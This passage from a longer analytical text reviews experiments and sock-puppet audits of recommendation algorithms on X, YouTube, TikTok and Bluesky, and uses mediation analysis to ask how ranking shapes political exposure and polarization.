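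| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06* |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04* |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00* |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01* |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02* |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00* | 0.00* |

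*Could be chance.

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small, but not trivial for seven weeks of reading a feed. If opinions follow a bell curve, it would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile in the conservative direction. Among people who started on the newest-first feed, about 25% of those switched to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on it. Those who were switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky favourably.

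Switching ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. About three times as many people took part in this part of the experiment as in the part that switched ranking on, so the researchers would very probably have seen it if switching off had reversed the effect of switching on.

Guess and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarization on Facebook and Instagram. Opinions about a war or a criminal case may be easier to shift than feelings about the parties, which many people have held for years.

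### Follows that outlast the ranking

To see how participants' feeds had changed, Gauthier and colleagues asked them to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then labelled the posts.

| Kind of post | Share of newest-first feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
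| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones, as one might expect in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between users, conservative posts were 20% more common in the ranked feed and liberal ones only 3% more common. The change in opinion seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the study had too few participants to test this reliably.

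The ranked feed also changed whom people followed. Among users who had started on the newest-first feed, 11.7% of those switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The additional political activists followed by the switched group were all conservative.

These follows then changed the newest-first feed, which has no ranking. The researchers compared what both groups saw, or would have seen, in that feed. Conservative accounts' share of posts was 9.0 percentage points higher, a rise of 60%, for people who had spent the seven weeks with ranking on. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6 to 15.5 points, but even 2.6 points would be noticeable.

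Users who left the ranked feed kept following the same kinds of accounts as before, and so kept seeing their posts. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching ranking off did so little. The same thing could have happened on Facebook and Instagram in 2020. The explanation would also fit an earlier experiment in which polarization fell when people stopped using Facebook altogether, because leaving a platform removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking.

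If this is right, then user feedback is partly an effect of the algorithm. Following an account is about as clear a signal as a user can give, and a company could reasonably say that she asked for its posts. But random assignment to the ranked feed caused some of these follows. In causal terms, a follow can be a mediator:

ranked feed → stranger's post → follow → later feeds, ranked or not

New follows also distort a newest-first baseline, as they did in the simulation of 100 accounts. If a rise of 9 percentage points is a 60% increase, then about 15% of the posts came from conservative accounts at first and about 24% afterwards. Suppose the ranked feed contains 27%. An auditor who compares the two feeds at the end would report an amplification of about 13%, but it would be 80% relative to the feed that users would have had without ranking.

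Following an account can still be the user's own choice if she would have done it knowing how it would change her feed. Many people use X to find accounts they did not know about. The experiment shows that ranking influenced these choices, but not that it overrode them.

### Why switching on and off might differ

The experiment randomly assigned users to have ranking switched on or off, but it did not randomise which feed they started with. Users had chosen that feed themselves or had never changed the default. Those who started on the newest-first feed were slightly older, more often had a college degree and were more likely to use X for serious news. After Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, the effects of switching ranking on and off still differed.

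The researchers could not adjust for traits they had not measured. People who chose to turn ranking off may want more control over what they read, and may react differently when a ranked feed comes back. Switching ranking on could then have a bigger effect in that group even if follows played no part. The researchers say they cannot rule this out.

This objection doesn't undermine the finding that switching ranking on changed opinions, at least for the sort of person who had been avoiding it. The explanation based on follows is less secure, because nobody in the experiment had ranking switched on and then off again. A better test would start with people who had never used the ranked feed, switch it on for a random half, and later switch it off for a random half of those. If the people whose ranking was switched off kept both their new follows and their changed opinions, the explanation would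 look much stronger.

The experiment also cannot show why X's ranking favoured conservative posts, because switching the ranking on introduced the designer's weights, the trained model and millions of other users' reactions together. Twitter's own long-running control group had shown a tilt to the right in 2020, before Musk owned the company. Musk therefore did not necessarily cause the tilt in 2023, although the cause may have changed by then.

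### Moving hostile posts up or down

Outsiders cannot edit X's ranking weights, but they can rearrange posts before they reach a user's screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with a browser extension in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Whenever a participant opened the ranked feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked the political ones for eight things, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile.

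The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 participants. For the first three days, the feeds stayed the same. Then the researchers moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted more of them for another, and compared each group with its own control group. Northeastern University quotes Chenyan Jia, a member of the team, as saying of the version that reduced hostile posts, "We didn't remove anything," so users could still reach those posts by scrolling far enough.

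According to the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the reduced group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group, and its feelings towards the other party were 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. The increased group saw 23% more hostile posts and felt 2.5 degrees colder. The true effects on feelings could be close to zero or nearly twice these estimates. Still, it is reassuring that opposite changes in exposure moved feelings in opposite directions. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly.

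Participants also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling through the calmer feed, and about five points more in the angrier one. The researchers found no lasting effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

This result is much more specific than those of the two experiments that switched ranking on or off. X's objective, its trained model and the user's history all stayed the same, and only the position or number of hostile posts changed. So hostile posts make people somewhat more hostile. Blaming X's ranking for this also requires evidence that it shows people more hostile posts. Milli's paired feeds are evidence that it did in 2023, when the share of political posts that were hostile to the other side was about a fifth higher in the ranked feed.

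Together, these findings make it plausible that X's ranking polarises its users. But when Gauthier and colleagues switched on the whole ranked feed that same year, affective polarisation did not change. The size of the increase in hostile posts does not obviously explain this, since it was about a fifth, similar to the increase that Piccardi and colleagues produced. Other changes in the ranked feed, such as the extra entertainment, may have offset the hostile posts, or the effect may be strong straight after a week of reading and then fade. The evidence so far does not show which explanation is right.

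The preprint also reports that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A model that promotes whatever draws engagement might therefore learn to promote political posts in general, including hostile ones, without learning anything about hostility.

### Comparing several ranking rules

Meta's 2020 project also included experiments that changed a single feature. In one, which Iyer describes, the researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds. Untrustworthy news fell from 6.2% to 2.5% of what those users saw, but polarization did not change significantly. In another, the researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. Facebook's choice to weight reshares heavily therefore affected what people saw, but any effect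 on their politics over three months was too small to detect.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended Piccardi's browser method to Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly gave 9,386 people either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings for the two parties by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler towards their own side.

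Two of the five rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning. The only difference between them was that one also moved down posts with insults or moral outrage. Only the ranking that did both had a statistically significant effect on polarization, but the difference between the two results was small enough to be chance, so the comparison does not establish that demoting outrage is what matters. A third ranking left existing posts where they were and added articles from reliable news organisations, and it worked about as well.

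People with the new rankings spent about 0.4 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.3 minutes more on X. This suggests that X, at least, could have made its feed less divisive without reducing the time people spent there, although companies often defend their rankings by saying that healthier ones would drive users away. The new rankings also made people's reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse, especially with the added news.

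The experiments above all started from a company's own ranking. In 2024 William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues built their own feeds from scratch on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders do this. The university's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of a small number of very active and extreme users.

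Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed showed users roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly over the eight weeks. The diversified feed showed less content that was toxic or expressed outrage than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

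The engagement feed is the most useful part of this experiment for judging intent. The researchers who designed it did not want to make anyone angry or sell advertisements, but outrage rose when they used a system to predict engagement. A feed full of outrage is therefore not enough to show that its designer wanted outrage. But the result makes it harder for a company that ranks by engagement to call the same outcome unforeseeable.

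It is less clear which part of the diversified feed produced the effect. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* says the feed only reduced the prominence of accounts that engagement ranking amplifies too much, without judging what they wrote. Northwestern's description adds that the design lowered the chance of toxic posts and raised the chance of constructive ones. If those were separate adjustments, the experiment tested them together. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the size of the effect might differ elsewhere.

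### With and without the platform's help

Researchers who work with a platform can change the real ranking on both phones and computers and record exactly what people saw. Andrew Guess accepted Meta's offer of data for this reason, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). But the company has a say in which questions the researchers ask. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to assess its independence, called its studies rigorous and carefully checked but concluded that "Meta set the agenda". The 63 emergency changes show that even when researchers have a partner inside the company, readers may not learn what the company was doing to the feed.

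Independent researchers choose their own questions, but they can observe less. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and X could have altered its ranking during the seven weeks without telling them. Browser extensions do not work in mobile apps, where people do most of their scrolling. These experiments are also expensive. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), a call for entries to the competition that produced three of the five rankings, put the cost of testing one ranking at about $50,000, mainly to recruit and pay participants.

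None of these independent experiments varied a platform's own weights, which is the most important gap for attributing harm. An outsider can show that moving hostile posts down makes people less hostile, but only the company can test the effect of lowering the reply weight from 5 to 1 without changing the model. The results of such tests mostly become public through leaks, as with Facebook's emoji weights.

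Even a company's tests usually change the feed for a small share of users, so people who write posts have no reason to behave differently. Munger objects that the 2020 experiment could not vary the platform's history or its effects on creators. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to reduce polarization more if a whole platform adopted them, because politicians and journalists would then gain from being constructive. That is a reasonable guess, although some might only learn to sound constructive. A platform could test it by changing the ranking for everyone in randomly chosen countries, so that most authors and their readers had the same ranking.

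## Audits with automated accounts

Outside researchers can control everything a user does by running the account themselves. They use automated accounts called sock puppets, which only follow a script. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, used copied TikTok accounts to compare ways of rejecting a topic. In the notation A(D, τ), the auditor sets the user's own information, τ, and leaves the algorithm, A, and everybody else's data, D, as they are on the live platform. If two groups of accounts differ only in what they watched, and their recommendations differ by more than those of identical accounts ordinarily do, the viewing caused the difference.

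### A hundred thousand viewers on YouTube

The classic case is *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues used a four-step audit to test whether YouTube leads people to increasingly extreme politics.

- *Create.* They started 100,000 automated browsers with no viewing history. The browsers were not logged in, because nobody could make that many Google accounts, but YouTube can still personalise through cookies.
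- *Train.* Each puppet watched 100 videos, for 30 seconds each, from one of five political groups ranging from very left to very right.
- *Record.* The researchers saved the puppet's homepage. They then started it on one of the training videos and had it follow the "up next" recommendation for 20 steps, as YouTube's autoplay does.
- *Compare.* They compared the recommendations that the five groups received.

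The comparison needs a measure of each video's politics. Haroon and colleagues looked at who had shared the video on Twitter and counted the well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) that these people followed:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

If the sharers followed 15 right-wing accounts and 5 left-wing ones, the slant is 0.5, which counts as "right". "Very right" starts at 0.6.

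Training had a large effect. The first video on the homepage was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing puppets and very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing ones. For centrist puppets, the first video was very right-wing 24% of the time, which suggests some rightward tilt that their own viewing does not explain.

The audit gave much less support to the "rabbit hole" idea, in which each recommendation is more extreme than the last. Over the 20 steps, the average slant of the like-minded videos went from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. An earlier version of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), referred to "increasingly radical content", but the published version calls the increase too small to matter much.

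Recommendations from channels that other researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic did become more common, rising from 1.2% of the total at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. Though these shares are small, 36% of the puppets were shown at least one such recommendation. Even a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one.

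### A viewer who accepts everything

Each puppet watched whatever came next, and Haroon and colleagues concede that they have no data on what real users would have clicked. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) argue in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that this gap matters a great deal. Puppets that blindly follow recommendations end up with more partisan or conspiratorial videos, but records of real viewing suggest that people mostly reach extreme videos in other ways, such as through links on other websites. The paradox is that the algorithm seems to favour extreme videos but not to drive people to watch them.

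To answer this, the researchers simulated a platform with 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The system recommended 20 videos at a time, choosing ones that similar users had watched. A few users valued far-right and far-left videos highly, while the rest got almost no value from them.

When the simulated users picked at random from the recommendations, extreme videos became more common. For users who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. When users picked according to how much they valued each video, those who started in the centre rarely watched an extreme one. For example, if 4 of the 20 recommended videos are far-right and a centrist values each of them a tenth as much as any other video, she would watch a far-right video about 2% of the time, compared with 20% for a random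 picker. The system then learns from her choices and recommends fewer far-right videos to her.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call a topic amplified only if a user watches more of it than she would by choosing from the whole catalogue according to her tastes. By this standard, the simulated system reduced the viewing of extreme videos on average. The effect does not depend on the videos being political, so videos about Japanese carpentry, which also have a small and keen audience, could follow the same pattern.

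The researchers compare their model to an existence proof. It shows that both sets of findings could be true at once, but not that YouTube works this way. The simulated users have fixed tastes and choose by what they value, so the model leaves out the possibility that a recommender changes people's tastes or exploits their impulses. The blind follower is also partly realistic, since someone who leaves autoplay running while cooking dinner does accept whatever comes next. Still, an auditor who wants to know what typical viewers will watch has to program some choice into the accounts.

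### Bots that copy a real person and then stop

An audit can base its automated accounts' choices on those of real people. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, started from records of what a large panel of Americans had viewed on desktop computers between October 2021 and December 2022. They selected 125 histories of 120 YouTube videos each. In 32 of these, the news viewing was almost entirely centrist, and in the other 93 it included a lot of far-right material. Only about 1% of the histories in their larger sample were like those 93, so a random draw of 125 would have contained one or two.

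For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. For the next 60 videos they behaved differently:

- The control bot watched what the real user had watched next.
- The up-next bot always took the top video in the sidebar.
- The random-sidebar bot picked from the first 30 videos in the sidebar.
- The random-homepage bot picked from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

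The researchers then calculated:

preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

Each channel has a partisanship score. The scores have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, and positive scores indicate the right. A video above 0.16 counts as far-right. If the control bot's videos average 0.15 and the up-next bot's average 0.10, the preference is 0.05, so the user watched videos that were more partisan than the ones YouTube would have chosen for her.

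| Rule the bot followed | Estimated preference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.36 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.20 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.59 |

All three estimates are positive, so relying on recommendations alone led to less partisan viewing. They are baselines from a regression that also accounts for what each user had watched. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, so twenty more widened it by about 0.04 to 0.06. The moderating effect was therefore strongest for heavy partisans, and the bots differed little for centrists. The gap did not change as the bots went further into their 60 videos, which is evidence against a rabbit hole. A further experiment with far-left histories gave similar results.

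Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how long YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to someone who has stopped watching them. Their bots copied a far-right viewer for 30 or 120 videos and then switched to copying a centrist. After about 30 centrist videos, the sidebar looked like a centrist's, however long the far-right history had been. The average homepage recommendation also settled in the moderate range after about 30 videos, but a few far-right ones still appeared after 90, and a longer far-right history slowed the change.

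### How much of the preference is the user's own

Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch on YouTube mostly reflects their own preferences, with recommendations playing "if anything, a moderating role". Their results are strong evidence that YouTube was not steadily moving viewers to the right in early 2023, but it is much less clear that they show that preferences mostly determine what people watch.

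The control bot copies the viewing of real users, who watched their videos on a platform that was already recommending things to them. They probably clicked on some of those videos because YouTube suggested them, and years of earlier suggestions may have influenced their tastes, much as X's ranked feed led people to follow accounts that stayed in their feeds afterwards. Suppose a user's videos would have averaged 0.05 without any recommendations, but past recommendations have raised the average to 0.12. If the up-next bot now averages 0.09, the formula gives a preference of 0.03 and a moderating recommender, even though recommendations account for 0.07 of the user's 0.12. The subtraction compares a user who chooses among recommendations with a bot that accepts them all, so it has no baseline without recommendations.

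YouTube changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, which weakens the argument that a system that moderates its users now is unlikely to have radicalised them in the past. According to the company, the changes reduced the time people spent watching "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50% to 70%. If so, the old algorithm was a cause of much of that viewing, and some people in the 2021–22 panel may have acquired their tastes under it. The moderation that the bots measured would also be partly a result of decisions YouTube's designers made in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that their findings apply only to the period after the change, since nobody can recreate the earlier YouTube to test it.

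The baseline is also a problem. Since the average score is zero, even random recommendations would look moderating when compared with a far-right viewer's own videos. If her videos average 0.15 and the up-next bot's average 0.10, for example, YouTube's recommendations are less partisan than her habits but far more partisan than a random draw. Haroon and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their very-right puppets had watched only very-right videos, yet about a third of the top recommendations were not very-right.

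The two audits' findings are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In both, recommendations leaned the same way as the viewer, but less far. The audits differ in what they count as the algorithm's contribution. Hosseinmardi and colleagues count only what goes beyond the user's own habits, which is the right comparison for asking whether YouTube made the user's viewing more partisan. Haroon's figures are more useful to someone who thinks YouTube should not recommend conspiracy channels to anyone, because the absolute number of such recommendations then matters more.

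Some doubts are more practical. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the panel left out phones. Auditors have to make many such choices, and *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI restaurant recommendations, cites research that found auditors rarely justify these choices in print. One of that audit's own early findings disappeared when its researchers corrected name-matching errors.

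### Accounts that follow nobody

If an automated account has no history, researchers don't have to ask where its preferences came from. For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 accounts on X for about six weeks around the 2024 US election. Thirty followed nobody, and none of the 120 liked, clicked or replied to anything.

The researchers identified the 20 authors that X showed most to the accounts that followed nobody, and gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed. Right-leaning authors made up 30.2% of this exposure and left-leaning authors 12.9%. Among the top 100 authors, the gap was smaller, at 31.4% against 20.8%. These accounts had given X almost nothing to learn from beyond a few randomly chosen interests, so their own behaviour is very unlikely to explain the tilt. The remaining explanations are the designer's choices and what the model had learned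 from other users.

Other accounts followed ten news outlets and a few politicians from one side. X showed that side's leading commentators to these accounts over 50% more than to politically balanced accounts, and showed these accounts less of the other side. Morosini and colleagues found that X's ranking added right-leaning posts to left-leaning accounts' feeds. Both findings can hold because the baseline was a balanced account's ranked feed in the first study and the same account's newest-first feed in Morosini's. Suppose right-leaning posts make up 10% of a left-leaning account's newest-first feed, 12% of its ranked feed and 20% of a balanced account's ranked feed. Ranking has then raised their share by a fifth, but the share is still 40% lower than in the balanced account's feed.

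### When watching is not enough

An audit can also find nothing because its accounts were not trained successfully. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) first had their automated accounts watch a large number of partisan videos, but TikTok's recommendations barely changed. They then had each account search for channels such as Fox News or MSNBC and watch the videos there. After three to five days, 17 of the 20 accounts passed a check that TikTok was recommending political videos and favouring the intended side. Without this check, Yan and Wu might have reported that TikTok treats partisans alike when it had not yet recognised their accounts as partisan. But the check also limits their results to the accounts whose training succeeded.

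They had these 17 accounts and five untrained ones open the comments on 65 election videos from politically neutral channels. All the accounts saw nearly the same top comments, but on about a quarter of the videos the order differed clearly more between the groups than within them. The comparison within groups is essential because even accounts with the same training do not see exactly the same order.

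It is less certain that the reordering favours a user's own side. Only five of the videos with strong reordering had a discussion mixed enough to test this. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top, while the pattern for left-leaning comments was inconsistent.

### Cartoons in Kyrgyz

Most audits of this kind concern American politics. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) based *Empire Amplifier* on the concerns of parents in Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic where Russian is still an official language. The parents feared that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz.

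Each puppet watched ten videos and then browsed for eight steps, choosing a recommendation or going back to the homepage. Puppets that had watched Russian children's videos got mostly Russian recommendations throughout, and those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults got mostly Kyrgyz ones. But for puppets that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos, Kyrgyz was the most common language only at the start. By the eighth step, YouTube was recommending English videos and videos without words more often than Kyrgyz ones.

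Escher and colleagues add that these puppets saw fewer Kyrgyz videos than new users did. That comparison is rather weak because the figures for new users come only from the homepage. The comparison between the child and adult puppets is stronger because both browsed in the same way.

Two Kyrgyz channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours of videos for children, so a shortage of videos does not fully explain the result. The model may have learned that families who watch Kyrgyz cartoons also watch foreign ones, in which case other users' feedback is part of the cause. Escher and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open, but they did find something parents can do. When a puppet first watched ten Kyrgyz videos for adults, as happens on a phone that a parent and child share, Kyrgyz videos were recommended more often than Russian or English ones at every step.

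This drift resembles the one Hosseinmardi and colleagues measured. In both audits, recommendations moved away from an account's minority taste. People who welcome a drift away from far-right videos may well object to a drift away from Kyrgyz-language videos, so calling the effect "moderating" involves a judgement about the content.

### AI agents as audit accounts

In most sock-puppet audits, a puppet's identity and its behaviour change together. An account meant to represent an older conservative man both looks and acts like one, so the auditor can't tell whether the platform responded to its identity or its behaviour. Morosini and colleagues separated the two in their audit of X. They wrote 14 personas, each with a background and political outlook based on US survey data, and ran 80 accounts for each persona. GPT-4o, a language model, chose each account's actions in character and could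 also ignore a post.

For each persona, 20 accounts gave X a birth date, name and location that matched the persona. Another 20 had a different birth date, 20 had a name suggesting a different gender, and 20 connected from a different place. The instructions to the language model stayed the same, so any consistent difference between these groups began with the changed signal. The difference may then have grown, because accounts that see different posts will also like different posts.

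The researchers measured how much more of each kind of post appeared in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed. The changed signals made little difference on average across all personas. Two of 18 effects were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correcting for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, when chance alone would produce about 13. Joint tests also indicated that X responded to the signals, but in different directions for different personas, so the effects mostly cancelled out on average. Morosini and colleagues treat these results as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

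Using AI agents partly addresses the complaint that puppets accept everything, but it adds the assumption that a language model can approximate what, say, a conservative retiree would like. This assumption matters less when comparing accounts with the same persona, because they share the same errors, and more for the amplification ratios, because X was learning from the model's choices.

### Purpose and effects on people

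All these audits vary what an account does or how it appears and record how the recommendations change, which can rule out some explanations. If a puppet had Ines's history without her replies, and the angry post still came first, her replies would not be needed to explain its rank. The designer's reply weight and other users' replies would remain possible causes, because a puppet cannot change either. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) states more generally that audits based on outputs give limited understanding of the underlying mechanisms.

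Audits are even less able to show what designers intended. The Kyrgyz audit, for instance, contains no evidence that YouTube's engineers wanted children to speak Russian. Audits can still help enforce rules that do not depend on intent. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, describes audits as an independent check on whether platforms comply with regulations such as the European Union's Digital Services Act.

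A sock puppet also cannot be radicalised or lose its language. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure effects on anyone's attitudes. The evidence about Kyrgyz children comes from separate fieldwork, in which researchers spent about eight months with 15 families in Bishkek. Of the 74 videos they saw children watch, 70 were in Russian, and the children often repeated lines from them. But some parents also spoke mostly Russian at home, and many adults thought it essential for getting ahead, so the children might have come to prefer Russian without YouTube. In a fair test, researchers would ask randomly chosen families to share a device for a year and then compare their children's speech with that of other children.

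## Dividing one effect among several causes

In February 2023, as in 2020, Twitter's ranked feed gave right-leaning accounts more extra reach than left-leaning ones. Ideally, an explanation would divide the gain among the company's choices, what the model had learned and what users did. Efstratiou and colleagues took a first step by checking which account characteristics were associated with extra reach.

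### Who gained and who lost

Efstratiou and colleagues reused the paired feeds from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. About 77% of the 806 participants leaned left, so the researchers matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. They then counted how many of these 376 people had at least one post from a given account in each feed.

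| Account | People reached, newest-first feed | People reached, ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 94 | 179 |
| Jack Posobiec, a right-wing activist | 31 | 63 |
| Hodgetwins, a conservative comedy duo | 11 | 50 |
| President Biden's official account | 74 | 68 |
| The New York Times | 56 | 23 |
| Associated Press | 52 | 12 |
| The Onion, a satirical newspaper | 46 | 3 |

An account counted as right-leaning if a clear majority of the participants who followed it leaned right. The label describes an account's audience rather than its posts, and even the rocket company SpaceX counted as right-leaning.

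Right-leaning accounts gained among Democrats, independents and Republicans. In Democrats' ranked feeds, they appeared about twice as often as one would expect from the accounts those people followed. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar pattern that summer, when ranking raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else.

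### What went along with the gains

Efstratiou and colleagues then ran a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with one characteristic when the others are equal. The outcome was the change in the number of people reached by each of the 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed. They used a language model to classify which posts were "agitating", meaning that they stirred up conflict.

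| Characteristic of the account | Link with the change in reach |
|---|---|
| Musk had replied to it or reposted it | Large gain (0.93 standard deviations) |
| More of its posts were agitating | Gain |
| Right-leaning rather than neutral | None detected (p = 0.92) |
| Paid verification rather than none | None detected (p = 0.39) |
| Left-leaning rather than neutral | Loss |
| Business or government verification rather than none | Loss |
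| More of its posts were political | Loss |

The p-value of 0.92 means that if being right-leaning made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 92% of the time. The right's advantage over neutral accounts disappeared once the regression controlled for the other characteristics. On average, 30% of right-leaning accounts' posts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Musk had also interacted with 17% of the right-leaning accounts and 4% of the left-leaning ones.

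Efstratiou and colleagues conclude that right-leaning accounts probably gained because of how they behaved and whom Musk noticed, not because of their politics. But left-leaning accounts still lost reach compared with neutral ones, so some gap between left and right probably remained. The characteristics together explained only about a quarter of the variation between accounts. The regression also left out accounts that few participants followed, including many that people saw only because the ranking had suggested them. The researchers call their work descriptive and the findings "not necessarily causal".

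### Direct and indirect effects

The political label made no difference once agitation was held equal, but this does not show that the ranking was politically neutral. Agitation may mediate the effect of an account's politics on its reach, and controlling for agitation would then remove the part of the effect that passes through it.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines this precisely. Suppose that 30% of a North Party account's posts are agitating, compared with 20% of a South Party account's, and that party membership causes the difference.

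- The *total effect* of party is the whole difference in extra reach between the two accounts.
- The *direct effect* is the difference that would remain if the North account posted agitating material only as often as the South account.
- The *indirect effect* is what the South account would gain if it posted agitating material as often as the North account but stayed in the South Party.

The table applies these definitions to three invented ranking rules.

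| Extra readers under the rule | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per percentage point of agitating posts | 150 − 100 = 50 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 150 − 100 = 50 |
| The same, plus 20 for every North account | 170 − 100 = 70 | 120 − 100 = 20 | 150 − 100 = 50 |
| 10 per point for North accounts, 5 for South accounts | 300 − 100 = 200 | 200 − 100 = 100 | 150 − 100 = 50 |

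Under the first rule, a regression that controlled for agitation would correctly find no separate effect of party. But if the designer stopped rewarding agitation, the gap of 50 readers would disappear, so the reward is a cause of the entire gap. The regression cannot detect this because it compares accounts that all faced the same reward, so measuring the reward's effect requires changing the reward.

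The finding for right-leaning accounts is at best like the first rule. It suggests that Twitter was not giving them much extra reach merely for being right-leaning, but it does not rule out harm from an objective that rewards agitation.

We cannot tell from the data whether agitation on Twitter is a mediator or a confounder. *DoWhy* (2021), a paper about software for causal analysis, describes an analyst who controls for a mediator and gets a precise estimate of zero when the true total effect is 10. Had the variable been a confounder, controlling for it would have been right. Joining a political movement may teach people to post combatively, which would make agitation a mediator. But combative people may also attract right-leaning followers whatever they post about, in which case a taste for conflict would cause both the label and the reach. In both cases, agitation still increases reach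 under the objective.

The third rule causes a further difficulty, because the direct and indirect effects add up to 150 while the total is 200. The other 50 readers require both North membership and the additional agitation. *Causal mediation analysis with one or multiple mediators* (2025) defines two versions of each effect, which gives two ways to reach 200. If agitation is held at the South's level, the direct effect is 100 and the matching indirect effect is also 100. If it is held at the North's level, they are 150 and 50. Party therefore directly accounts for either half or three quarters of the gap, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two.

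The right version depends on the question. Pearl distinguishes these *natural* effects, which leave each account's behaviour at the level it would have under one party or the other, from *controlled* effects, which set everyone's behaviour to one chosen level. If moderators removed every agitating post, the third rule would produce no gap, so the controlled direct effect at that level is zero.

Pearl also discusses hiring discrimination, where an American court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else had been the same. This is a question about the direct effect of race. A platform using the first rule would pass the same test with party in place of race, but it could still fail a rule against indirect discrimination, like the one the Dutch human rights institute applied to Facebook's job ads.

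### Where Musk's replies belong

Musk's interactions are even harder to attribute to one cause than agitation is. They had the strongest link with reach, although this meant reaching about 1.5 more of the 376 participants. The researchers did not count these accounts' posts when they appeared only underneath Musk's replies, so those appearances don't explain the link. They did count his reposts, but these made up only about 6% of the interactions.

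Musk's replies may be another mediator, because right-leaning accounts were more likely to get them. They may also be a result of the extra reach, since Musk read Twitter and was more likely to come across accounts that the ranking was already promoting. In that case, controlling for his replies removes part of the effect the regression is meant to explain.

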